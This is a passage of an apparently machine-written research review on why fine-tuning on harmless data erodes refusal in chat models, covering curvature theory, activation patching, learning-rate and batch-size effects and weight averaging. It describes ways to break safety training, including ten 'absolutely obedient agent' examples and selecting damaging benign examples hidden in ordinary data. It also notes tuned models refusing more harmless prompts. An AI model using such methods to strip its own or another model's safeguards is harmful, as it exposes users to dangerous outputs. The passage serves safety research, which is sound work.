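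Guo and colleagues also trained versions on only 256 safety examples, which takes about 64 steps and has a ceiling of 0.00128, almost the same as for the later fine-tuning. The final ASR of these versions was 85.7% in Llama and 72.4% in Qwen. Versions with about 40 times as much safety training had a final ASR 26 points lower in one model and 5 points lower in the other. The two safety datasets also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate training length.

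Later fine-tuning can undo refusal without reversing the weight changes made by safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B during LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. It compared their movement with a safety direction, found by training the model further on safe preferences, and two danger directions, found by training it on harmful data. Refusal failed even though movement along the safety direction stayed near zero, while movement along the danger directions grew throughout fine-tuning.

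### The Fisher matrix and the quartic law

Why would harmless data push the weights in a harmful direction at all? Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical answer, based on the Fisher information matrix:

F = E[ s sᵀ ], where s = ∇ log π(y | x)

The vector s lists how much the log-probability of a reply changes as each weight changes. The average runs over safety prompts and the safe model's own replies. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the KL divergence of the new model from the safe one is approximately

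harm ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Each eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction. The penalty for moving a distance a along it is about ½λa². A direction is "sharp" if its eigenvalue is large and "flat" if its eigenvalue is near zero.

Springer and colleagues estimated F on 100 safe replies and found that the eigenvalues fall off steeply, so a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. If d of the n directions are sensitive, a random direction has about d/n of its squared length in them. With 10 sensitive directions and 7 billion weights, that fraction is one in 700 million, which would explain why the basin is so wide under random noise.

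Their argument is that training doesn't stay at right angles to the sensitive directions, even if it starts that way. Let g be the gradient of the later fine-tuning loss at the starting weights θ*, and let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps,

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) H g + smaller terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Let P keep only the part of a movement that lies in the sensitive directions. If the gradient starts at right angles to them, Pg is zero and the first term disappears. What remains is

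sensitive drift = (t²/2) P H g

Let γ be the size of PHg, with each direction weighted by the square root of its curvature. Harm is half the square of the weighted drift, so

harm ≈ ½ (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time t multiplies the harm by 16 if the gradient does not initially overlap with the sensitive directions. If it overlaps from the start, the drift grows in proportion to t and the harm in proportion to t², so doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 4. Springer and colleagues expect this simpler case when the data directly changes safety behaviour.

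The quartic law holds under three conditions: sensitivity lies in a few sharp directions, the gradient starts almost at right angles to them, and the curvature of the new task bends the path towards them, so that γ is above zero. The derivation also assumes smooth functions, a short training time and a starting model that already fits the safety data perfectly, though an appendix relaxes the last of these. Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment as "structurally inevitable", but that is true only where the conditions hold.

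The proof also has a gap. The error in the approximation for harm grows as the cube of the total movement, which grows in proportion to t. At small t, an error of order t³ can be larger than a term of order t⁴. When t is 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴. The stated lower bound could therefore be negative exactly where the law should apply. Assuming that movement outside the sensitive directions has no effect on refusal would close the gap, but that is a much stronger assumption than low average curvature.

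### Does the timing fit?

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, then calculated how much of the total weight change lay in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was usually higher for data that made the models more harmful, though one set of Alpaca examples, chosen for its damaging gradients, was an exception. Under LoRA, the relationship was unclear. These results support the role of sensitive directions, but they don't distinguish t⁴ from t² or any other curve because the study didn't test how harm grew over time.

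In Qi and colleagues' run on harmful examples, the ASR had risen by 20.9 points after two steps and by 74.9 after four, a factor of 3.6. The t² case predicts a factor of 4, and the quartic law predicts 16. Springer and colleagues would also expect the t² case here, because the data directly teaches harmful answers. But the ASR can't exceed 100%, so a 16-fold rise from 20.9 points was impossible, and the ASR measures something different from the harm in the formula.

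The SQL run is a harder test of the quartic law because its data is harmless. If the law held for all 600 steps, the first 10 would cause about one part in 13 million of the final harm, but they caused 90% of it. The law applies only to an unspecified early period, so it could still describe growth within those 10 steps, which Qi and colleagues did not report separately. It still wouldn't explain why the harm almost stopped growing afterwards.

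Warm-up is a bigger problem for the theory. With infinitely small steps, the learning rate changes how fast the weights move along a path but not the path itself, so a run of more than 600 steps should end in almost the same place with or without 10 steps of warm-up. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, refusal rates differed greatly between the two. This suggests that the length of individual steps, the noise in early batches or Adam's scaling matters here, and the theory leaves out all three.

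Wang and colleagues found yet another time course. In their run, the weights drifted quickly along the danger directions at first, while an automatic safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the drift slowed, but the score fell from 4 to below 1. The late collapse looks like a basin with a steep edge. However, the quartic law predicts drift that starts slowly and speeds up, which is the opposite of what they measured. (Their danger directions come from training on harmful data, so they may differ from the sensitive directions of the Fisher matrix.)

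One result does support the idea that harmless data can weaken safety even when it doesn't obviously conflict with it at first. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradient of harmful training data, then fine-tuned Llama on the 100 that matched least. In the version trained on 256 safety examples, the attack success rate (ASR) still rose to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random examples. Avoiding conflicting examples therefore helped, but most of the damage remained. This could be because the updates turned towards safety-sensitive directions during training, or because they overlapped slightly with those directions from the start.

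### Refusal signals that survive inside the model

Guo and colleagues also examined what changes inside a model when it stops refusing. They used the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. First they applied the logit lens, a technique that converts the hidden state at each layer into next-token scores as if that layer were the last. At the position where the reply begins, they compared the highest score among refusal tokens with the highest among compliance tokens:

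refusal margin = highest refusal score − highest compliance score

Before the later fine-tuning, the refusal scores rose through the late layers and ended above the compliance scores. Afterwards, the refusal scores still rose, but the compliance scores rose earlier and further, so the refusal signal was still present but no longer determined the output.

To test which layers were responsible, Guo and colleagues took the hidden state at one layer of the original model and copied it into the fine-tuned model, for the same prompt. This is called activation patching. They measured how much of the lost margin came back:

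effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (original margin − fine-tuned margin)

The effect was larger at later layers. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin, and copying in the other direction turned the original model's margin negative.

The 96.9% figure is weak evidence about the damage's location. Only a normalization and one matrix multiplication separate the final layer's state from the token scores, so copying that state nearly copies the output, and a value close to 100% would be expected wherever the damage occurred. The weaker effect of patching earlier layers is better evidence, since it suggests that late layers override a good state when they receive one. It isn't conclusive, though, because the patch replaces the state at only one position, and later layers still use the fine-tuned model's states at all earlier positions.

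Refusal was also easy to restore. Training on 10 safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. Without any further training, forcing responses to begin with "I'm sorry" cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 safety examples and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one trained on 256. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the internal representations remained intact.

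Easy recovery is weaker evidence than it seems that the original safety training survived. Starting a response with a refusal also made base models look safe, even though they had never had safety training. A model may also relearn refusal quickly just because a few opening words are easy to teach. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 95.5%. Training for 10 epochs on one carefully chosen refusal then brought the ASR to zero. At their learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, those 10 steps could move a weight by only about 0.0002.

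Recovery can be just as easy after harmful fine-tuning, which seems to damage the model's internal refusal signals more. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10 harmful examples and tracked the directions in its hidden states linked to refusal. As training went on, harmful requests activated these directions less and less, and the directions shifted. Harmful data may damage a refusal signal that harmless data leaves mostly in place, but this comparison is tentative because the two papers measure the signal differently.

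### Is the safe model's geometry sharp or flat?

Springer and colleagues describe alignment as lying in a few sharp directions, but Guo and colleagues, who measured the same kind of matrix, describe the safety-trained model as flat. Guo and colleagues' extra safety training lowered that matrix's largest eigenvalue by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the eigenvalue 11.2-fold for one weight matrix in the last layer, while most middle layers became even flatter. The corresponding rise for a science task was only 1.2-fold.

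Part of the disagreement is about wording, because a model's sensitivity can be low overall and still lie mostly in a few directions. Both papers find that a few directions account for most of the curvature. Springer and colleagues looked at how quickly the eigenvalues fall off within one model, whereas Guo and colleagues also compared the eigenvalues' absolute size before and after training.

The rest may depend on how close the model is to giving up its refusal. Suppose the first token is a choice between refusing and complying, and the refusal score exceeds the compliance score by a margin m. The chance of complying is 1/(1 + eᵐ), and the curvature with respect to m is that chance times the chance of refusing. If training lowers the margin at a steady pace:

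| Margin m | Chance of complying | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.018 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.105 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.25 |
| −2 | 88.1% | 0.105 |

The first two units of movement raise the chance of complying by less than 2 points, while the fifth and sixth raise it by 38. The curvature is 100 times higher at the edge than at the starting point. So when a model refuses with near certainty, small movements barely weaken refusal, but larger ones weaken it sharply. This simple picture reproduces the shape of the basin and the late collapse that Wang and colleagues saw, even with a straight path.

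Some of the renewed sharpness may be a result of lost refusal rather than its cause, because Guo and colleagues calculated their matrix from gradients on refusals, and those gradients grow as refusals become less likely. It can't all be a result, because a general fall in the probability of refusing would tend to raise the curvature in every layer, and in the middle layers the curvature kept falling.

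### One change seen from two sides

The two explanations are compatible, because one describes which outputs change and the other describes which changes to the weights cause this. Guo and colleagues measured the refusal margin only at the reply's first token, so their results show the late layers changing the same prediction that Qi and colleagues found most affected. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports both effects in models fine-tuned on harmful data. Across five models, the probability of a refusal opening fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. In the later layers, predictions related to agreement and program code replaced those related to refusal.

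The explanations differ more in the defences they suggest. The explanation by position led to a loss function that works as a defence, at least in the two models Qi and colleagues tested. The most obvious defence based on geometry is to freeze the weights that matter most for refusal. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites two earlier studies that tried this, and in both the model still lost its safety. The remaining weights can apparently learn to produce the same compliant opening.

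## How do learning rate, batch size and training length affect the loss of refusal?

Of these three settings, the learning rate has the clearest effect on how much refusal survives later fine-tuning. Models trained at higher rates lose more of it. Batch size has a smaller and less consistent effect, and epochs after the first often change little. Most of the evidence comes from open models with one to eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on harmless instructions.

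### Eight runs on Alpaca

Qi and colleagues published the first systematic comparison in 2023. They removed the safety-related examples from the Alpaca dataset, then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on the remaining examples, about 50,000. They tried two learning rates and four batch sizes, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers to the HEx-PHI requests. The original model's ASR was 0.3%. The table also gives the number of steps and the most a single weight could move (learning rate × steps), both calculated from the settings.

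| Batch size | Steps | ASR at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Ceiling | ASR at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,125 | 23.6% | 0.063 | 46.4% | 0.156 |
| 32 | 1,563 | 20.6% | 0.031 | 37.9% | 0.078 |
| 64 | 781 | 15.8% | 0.016 | 31.5% | 0.039 |
| 128 | 391 | 16.1% | 0.008 | 34.2% | 0.020 |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the attack success rate (ASR) at every batch size. Reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 raised the ASR by 7.5 points at the lower learning rate and 12.2 points at the higher one. With only one result per setting, the 7.5-point increase could be chance, since Fraser and colleagues got a nine-point gap in a small Llama model by changing only the random seed. Still, the ASR rose with the smaller batch size at both learning rates.

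Qi and colleagues suggest that high learning rates and small batches produce larger, less stable updates, which push the model further from its safety training. They didn't report how well each of the eight models learned from Alpaca. The models trained at the lower rate may have kept more refusals partly because they learned less.

The official recipe for Llama-2 recommended a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128. Following it would still have raised the attack success rate from 0.3% to 16.1%, so careless settings worsened the damage but weren't its only cause.

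### More epochs

At the official settings, training longer made little difference. Llama-2's attack success rate (ASR) was 16.1% after one epoch, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it fell from 31.8% to 27.3% and then 23.0%.

The decline may reflect a loss of capability rather than a return of refusal. Only replies that completely fulfilled the request counted as harmful, and Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting made the models worse at writing them. After just one epoch, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, a set of everyday questions that a judge model marks from 1 to 10, fell from 8.00 to 6.68.

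Length matters more when training is very short. Qi and colleagues also trained both models on just 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient agent", at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama-2:

| Epochs | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ASR | GPT-3.5 Turbo, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 72.1% | 49.1% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 87.3% |

For Llama-2, each epoch was a single step. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose steeply over the first five steps and then levelled off, much as it did within the first 10 steps on SQL data in the 2024 experiments. One epoch on Alpaca takes hundreds of steps, so a comparison of one, three and five epochs probably starts after most of the loss of refusal has happened. If so, stopping after one epoch instead of three would preserve very little refusal.

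### Tuning the settings

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) go further than the 2023 paper, arguing that the loss of safety often comes more from poor optimization choices than from any inherent trade-off. Their main dataset was Dolly, which contains about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks.

The study used AdamW by default, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 8 on each of two GPUs. It then varied the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation in Llama-2-7B-Chat and a 1B Llama 3.2 model, adding epochs where these changes slowed learning. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation all reduced the attack success rate, while MT-Bench scores stayed similar. Batch size and gradient accumulation both change the effective batch size, so their results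 test the same setting.

Kim and colleagues also varied training length. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the attack success rate stayed high however long they trained, in line with the 2023 results. At a lower learning rate with more epochs, the attack success rate fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, and the MT-Bench score was about 3.9, similar to or better than before.

They then compared the default settings with the best ones they found, which they call the "best tuned model". The requests came from AdvBench:

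| Model | Fine-tuning data | ASR, default settings | ASR, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Dolly | 63.46% | 13.27% |
| Phi-3, 3 billion weights | Dolly | 49.04% | 18.27% |

These large reductions appear in three model families, but the tuned settings still left ASRs of 13% in Qwen and 18% in Phi.

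### Does the claim hold up?

To show that poor settings cause the loss of refusal, a study needs models trained with better settings that learn the new task equally well. Kim and colleagues checked this with MT-Bench. Llama trained on Dolly scored higher with tuned settings than with the defaults (4.89 against 4.46), but Llama trained on Alpaca scored lower (4.67 against 4.98). Neither gap means much, because their MT-Bench scores evidently vary by half a point or more for reasons other than the settings. For example, they list a score of 3.88 for a Dolly model with the same ASR (15.96%) as the one that scored 4.46.

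MT-Bench also measures general helpfulness rather than how much a model has learned from Dolly. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which scored 5.40 before fine-tuning, 3.92 after training on all of Alpaca and 3.36 after all of Dolly. The model scored highest before fine-tuning, so a high score afterwards may mean that the model has changed little. A better check would be the loss on held-out Dolly examples, or accuracy on a task that the original model does badly.

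The tuned models were also less helpful on difficult harmless prompts. These come from WildJailbreak and resemble jailbreaks in form but ask for nothing harmful. After training on Dolly, the results were:

| Model | Jailbreak ASR, default | Jailbreak ASR, tuned | Harmless prompts, default | Harmless prompts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57.50% | 48.85% | 80.48 | 74.76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 83.10% | 66.70% | 88.57 | 80.00 |
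| Phi-3 | 79.95% | 65.65% | 82.86 | 77.62 |

Part of the safety gain therefore looks like general caution. For Llama and Qwen, compliance with harmless prompts fell more than half as much as the jailbreak success rate. Compliance with plain AdvBench requests fell much more than either, so caution is unlikely to explain all of that drop. But nearly half of the jailbreaks still worked on the tuned Llama model, so good settings protected it mainly against direct requests.

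Keyword scoring probably exaggerates the gain. The phrases that marked a reply as safe included "illegal" and even "Hello!". One reply that Kim and colleagues quote as a success says the user can't create and distribute fake news, but it contains none of the listed phrases, so the script would have counted it as harmful. Dolly's answers are plain and human-written, and a model that imitates them may decline requests without the stock phrases. A model that has changed less will keep those phrases and score better, even if it is no safer.

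A GPT-4o judge also rated the replies, from 1 (safe) to 5. The average fell from 1.594 to 1.338 on Dolly and from 1.634 to 1.340 on Alpaca. Measured from the minimum of 1, those are reductions of 43% and 46%, while the keyword ASR fell by 71% and 56%. The judge supports the direction of the result but suggests a more modest effect. (The AdvBench figures in the comparison of several models are supposed to come from a judge as well, but for Llama they are identical to the keyword scores.)

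Another weakness is that Kim and colleagues seem to have chosen the best settings by their ASR on the same 520 requests they used to report it, since they describe no separate set for choosing them. Picking the lowest of several noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Some of the gain did carry over to a second set of harmful instructions, where the tuned Llama model's ASR was 5.0%, against 8.6% for the default. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the tuned model did slightly worse than the default, at 6.37% against 5.66%.

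The baseline may also have been unusually bad. Kim and colleagues say that their defaults follow the 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, but that paper used a batch size of 128 on Alpaca, not 8 per GPU. Qi and colleagues' Llama-2 model had an ASR of 5.2% on the same AdvBench requests, also measured by keywords, compared with 8.08% for Kim and colleagues' "best tuned" model. The comparison is rough, because differences in epochs or phrase lists could explain some of the gap, but it suggests that some of the benefit of tuning came from undoing a small batch size.

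Training settings account for a good deal of the damage, but these experiments don't show that they account for most of it when the model learns the fine-tuning data equally well. For example, tuned settings reduced the attack success rate on the ten obedient-agent examples from 45.77% to zero. This is impressive only if the model still took on the obedient identity, because a model that learned nothing from the examples would also keep refusing. The reported MT-Bench score, 3.03 in both cases, doesn't show whether the model learned the identity.

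### Weight averaging and gradient clipping

Kim and colleagues also propose a method that avoids the search for good settings. During fine-tuning, they keep an exponential moving average of the weights:

θ_avg ← η θ_avg + (1 − η) θₜ

Here θₜ is the model after step t, and η sets how much weight the previous average keeps. The average starts at the original model and is meant to retain some of that model's safety.

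The reported results are better than those of tuning. On Dolly, Llama-2's ASR was 2.70%, and on Alpaca 3.08%, with MT-Bench scores of 4.33 and 5.38. The score on harmless WildJailbreak prompts was 80.00, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, so this gain didn't come from extra caution. Varying η and the time between updates on Dolly gave:

| η | Update every | ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
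| No averaging | – | 15.96% | 4.46 |
| 0.01 | 1 step | 10.19% | 4.00 |
| 0.25 | 1 step | 2.70% | 4.33 |
| 0.4 | 1 step | 0.0% | 3.29 |
| 0.25 | 5 steps | 12.12% | 3.56 |
| 0.25 | 10 steps | 12.69% | 3.51 |

The formula as it stands can't explain these results. After t steps, the original model's share of the average is ηᵗ. At η = 0.25, that is about one part in a million after 10 steps, and the average trails the newest weights by only a third of a step, so the averaged model should be almost identical to the ordinary fine-tuned one. If each training step instead started from the average, this would be equivalent to cutting the learning rate by a quarter, which also seems far too small a change to explain the results.

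A rule that pulled the weights a quarter of the way back to the *original* model after every step would fit better. The weights could then move at most about three steps' worth from their starting point, or thirty if the pull came every 10 steps. This is a guess about the implementation, but it would explain why less frequent updates protected so much less. It would also mean that the method strictly limits how far the weights move rather than smoothing their path.

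Kim and colleagues got clearer evidence from a simpler experiment, in which they mixed the weights of the original and fine-tuned models after training. An equal mix reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 3%, while MT-Bench scores stayed fairly steady.

They also tested gradient clipping, which scales a gradient down whenever its overall size exceeds a limit. It reduced Llama-2's ASR on AdvBench from 15.96% to 9.62%, but the score on harmless prompts fell from 80.48 to 73.33. Scaling every gradient equally has little effect on Adam's updates, so clipping probably helped by reducing the influence of the few batches with unusually large gradients.

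### The data can matter more than the settings

Fine-tuning the same model on some datasets does little or no damage to refusal. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on samples of ORCA, a Microsoft collection of instructions answered with detailed explanations. The ASR was 0.0% after 15,000 examples and 0.19% after 50,000, and MT-Bench scores were at least as good as those after fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca.

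They compared each dataset with a set of safety examples, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. ORCA was the most similar, but its score was only 0.013, so they doubt that similarity explains the result. Another possible explanation is that ORCA's answers came from OpenAI's chat models. Those answers may begin much like Llama-2's own replies, or even include some refusals, so training on them may change the model's first tokens less. Nobody seems to have tested this.

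Guan and colleagues looked for the opposite, harmless examples that do the most damage. They scored each example by the squared size of its gradient and found that the top scorers nearly all had very short answers. Training on them made the model unsafe but terse. They therefore added a term that favours longer answers:

score = log(squared gradient size + 1) + log(answer length + 1)

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples and had GPT-4o rate the model's answers to HEx-PHI for harm from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.71 with examples from Dolly and 3.47 with examples from Alpaca. With 100 random examples, the averages were 1.21 for Dolly and 1.13 for Alpaca, about the same as the original model's 1.18. The settings were the same, so the difference in harm came from the choice of examples alone.

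Whether a setting is safe also depends on the model. With the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, 100 random Alpaca examples were enough to raise the ASR of the Llama 3.1 model that Guo and colleagues tested to 59.6%.

With the damaging examples, Guan and colleagues varied three settings:

- **Learning rate.** Harm rose with the rate and levelled off above 5 × 10⁻⁵. They suggest a lower rate as a simple defence.
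- **Number of examples.** Harm peaked at 50 to 100 examples, then declined. Adding more examples means more steps, but each addition ranks lower on the score and so does less damage.
- **Batch size.** Of the sizes 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40, harm was greatest at 10 to 20.

Smaller batches did not always produce more harmful models. Five epochs on 100 examples take 250 steps at batch size 2 and 25 at batch size 20, so the most harmful runs were not the longest. Perhaps the runs with tiny batches overfitted and the models wrote poorer harmful answers, which the judge would rate lower.

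Guan and colleagues also hid the damaging examples in ordinary data, using them to replace 1% of a set of 2,000 Dolly examples, and trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Smaller batches again did more damage, because fewer ordinary examples dilute the gradient of a damaging one. The researchers warn that people with little computing power, who tend to use small batches, may face a higher risk.

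A high learning rate isn't always bad for safety, however. Guan and colleagues took a model that their 100 examples had already made harmful and trained it further on 2,000 clinical questions and answers:

| Learning rate of the clinical training | Harm score afterwards |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.39 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.20 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.78 |

In this case, the highest learning rate left the model safest. A high rate seems to erase more of what the model learned before, which is usually refusal but here was compliance.

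### Low learning rates also spare other abilities

If that is right, the same settings should also affect abilities unrelated to safety, and several recent papers report that they do. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that using a smaller learning rate to train on a specialist subject greatly reduced the loss of general abilities, but didn't always eliminate it. Results in the subject itself were comparable to those at higher learning rates.

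A small learning rate can reduce forgetting but also limit improvement on the new task. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), Qwen3-4B was trained to write Galician. With ordinary fine-tuning, its tie-adjusted win rate against the original model was 89.0% (50% would mean no improvement), but it lost an average of 14.3 points across four general tests. With a small learning rate, it lost only 0.7 points, but its win rate was 77.5%.

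The most careful study of this kind, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), also includes safety tests. Joshi, Srebro and Malach fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks for two epochs, at seven learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and three batch sizes, with three seeds per setting. They chose settings on one part of each test and reported results on the rest, except for the tool-use task, which had too few questions to split. This avoids the main faults in choosing the "best tuned model".

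For each task, they picked the settings with the best sum of the gain on the new task and the change in nine older abilities. Two of the nine were safety tests, WildGuardTest for harmful requests and WildJailbreak for jailbreaks. Higher scores are better:

| New task | Learning rate (batch size 16) | Gain on new task | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77.2 | 21.5 |
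| Chemistry questions | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 34.6 | 75.1 | 18.0 |
| Tool use | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 28.5 | 73.8 | 17.6 |
| Bar exam questions | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.3 | 65.2 | 10.7 |

After fine-tuning on chemistry and tool use, the model scored two to four points lower on each safety test. These results support the claim about poor settings better than the MT-Bench comparisons do, because the model was bad at both tasks beforehand and clearly learned a great deal.

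On the bar exam, no setting that Joshi and colleagues tried gave a large gain while preserving older abilities. The best compromise lowered the WildGuardTest score by 12 points and halved the WildJailbreak score. When they allowed an average loss of no more than two points across the older abilities, the gain on the bar exam shrank from 23.3 points to 7.3. Some tasks therefore involve a trade-off, at least with ordinary fine-tuning.

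At the highest learning rate, scores on tests that require a written answer, including both safety tests, fell by 20 to 49 points on average, while multiple-choice scores fell by only 3 to 8. The model had apparently kept much of its knowledge but lost the habit of answering in the right way, which includes refusing when it should.

Their findings on the other settings agree only partly with the earlier ones. A third epoch at a low learning rate brought small gains on chemistry and little further forgetting, which fits the weak effect of extra epochs on Alpaca. But at low learning rates, batches of 16 generally taught the new task at least as well as larger ones, with no extra forgetting, whereas both Qi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found small batches worse for refusal. Their measure of forgetting may explain the difference, since an average over nine abilities could hide a change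 in refusal. For now, advice to use large batches has much weaker support than advice to use a low learning rate.

### Learning rate or total movement?

A lower learning rate makes each update to the weights smaller, so a fixed number of steps changes the weights less in total. If the loss of refusal depended only on that total, a lower rate would offer no real protection, because training for longer to compensate would remove just as much refusal.

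Kim and colleagues trained for more epochs at the lower learning rate and still got a lower ASR, which seems to be evidence against this. But the weights may have moved less in those runs, because the schedule multiplied the learning rate by 0.85 at intervals, normally once per epoch. With that decay, ten epochs at a tenth of the rate add up to only 54% of one epoch at the full rate, and no number of epochs would bring the total above two thirds. Kim and colleagues did find that models whose weights had moved further tended to have a higher ASR, but in a search like theirs, distance probably rises with learning rate.

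The eight Alpaca runs are more informative because they include pairs with similar ceilings. A learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ with batch size 64 gave a ceiling of 0.016 and an ASR of 15.8%, while 5 × 10⁻⁵ with batch size 128 gave 0.020 and 34.2%. Moving 25% more hardly seems enough to double the ASR.

The ceiling assumes that all steps point in the same direction. If they pointed in random directions, distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the higher-rate run in that pair would have gone 1.8 times as far. In another pair, the run at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batch size 16 has a ceiling 3.2 times as high as the run at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batch size 128, and would still have gone 1.1 times as far if the steps were random. Yet its ASR was lower, at 23.6% against 34.2%. This suggests that long steps do more damage than short ones over the same distance, though a gap of 10.6 points between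 two single runs isn't conclusive.

Joshi and colleagues provide a similar comparison with three seeds. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU and measured five other abilities, including the two safety tests:

| Learning rate, batch size | Relative ceiling | Change on MMLU | Average change on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵, 16 | 1.6 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
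| 5 × 10⁻⁵, 128 | 1.0 | +9.3 | −33.0 |

The low-rate run learned more and forgot nothing on average, even though it could have moved the weights further than the other run. By the random estimate, it would have moved them only about half as far, so this pair alone doesn't show whether total movement matters most. Joshi and colleagues also measured how far the weights actually moved, in several ways, hoping to use the distance as an early warning of forgetting. They found no noticeable difference between the settings that caused catastrophic forgetting and those that didn't. This is the most direct evidence that total movement isn't what matters most, although it concerns forgetting in general rather than refusal alone.

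Long steps may do more harm because Adam's steps stay about as long as the learning rate allows, even late in training. In the few directions where refusal is most sensitive, the weights may keep bouncing back and forth by an amount that depends on the learning rate and the noise in each batch, but not on how long training lasts. This would explain all three results on Alpaca: more harm at higher learning rates, somewhat more with small batches, and no increase with extra epochs.

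Bouncing can't be the whole explanation for the forgetting. Joshi and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve during each run, which should have reduced any bouncing by the end, but their high-rate models still forgot a great deal. They also used warm-up and clipped large gradients, so a few very large early steps are unlikely to explain the forgetting either. In their runs, catastrophic forgetting began early. Long steps may move the model to a different region of weight space from which later, smaller steps don't bring it back.

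### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive test would start from one safety-trained model and vary the learning rate while holding the product of learning rate and number of steps constant. There are two ways to do this, each with a different complication.

The first version changes the batch size in proportion to the learning rate. On 50,000 examples, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ with batches of 16 and a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 64 both give a ceiling of 0.016 in one epoch. Both models see the same data once, but the low-rate run has noisier gradients. The second version keeps the batch size at 64 and trains the low-rate model for four epochs. This keeps the noise per batch the same, but the low-rate model sees every example four times. If the lower rate preserved more refusal in both versions, neither noise nor repetition could easily explain it.

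Researchers should also save the models often and measure their distance from the original weights, because the ceiling doesn't account for how much the steps cancel. They could then plot ASR against distance for each learning rate. If the curves coincided, the loss of refusal would depend on distance, and a low rate would only delay it. If the low-rate curve stayed lower, the length of the steps would matter too. They could also plot ASR against the loss on held-out examples of the new task. This plot would be the most useful to someone adapting a model, because it would show whether a low rate preserves more refusal for the same amount of learning.

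The warm-up and decay should cover the same fraction of each run, and every setting needs several seeds. To avoid the problems with earlier comparisons, the researchers would use one set of harmful requests to choose any best setting and another to report its results, score responses with a judge rather than by keywords, and also test harmless prompts. For a model with seven or eight billion parameters, this would take a few dozen ordinary fine-tuning runs, fewer than Joshi and colleagues have done.

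## Does low-rank fine-tuning protect refusal, and does the rank matter?

Models fine-tuned on harmless data usually keep more of their refusals with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. It is much less clear that the low rank is the reason. Researchers tend to run the two methods at learning rates that change a model at different speeds, and few have varied the rank while holding everything else fixed.

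### From 100 examples to 5,000

Guo and colleagues compared three methods on the same Llama and Qwen chat models they used to study why refusal breaks. They fine-tuned each model for five epochs on harmless Alpaca examples, using full fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 32 with α = 64, or adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM). ASAM changes all the weights but uses a different update. At each step, it looks within a radius ρ for the small weight change ε that raises the training loss L the most, and follows the gradient from that worse point. In effect, it minimizes

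max L(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

The "adaptive" version measures the radius relative to the size of each weight. Training then favours flat regions, where small changes in the weights hardly raise the loss.

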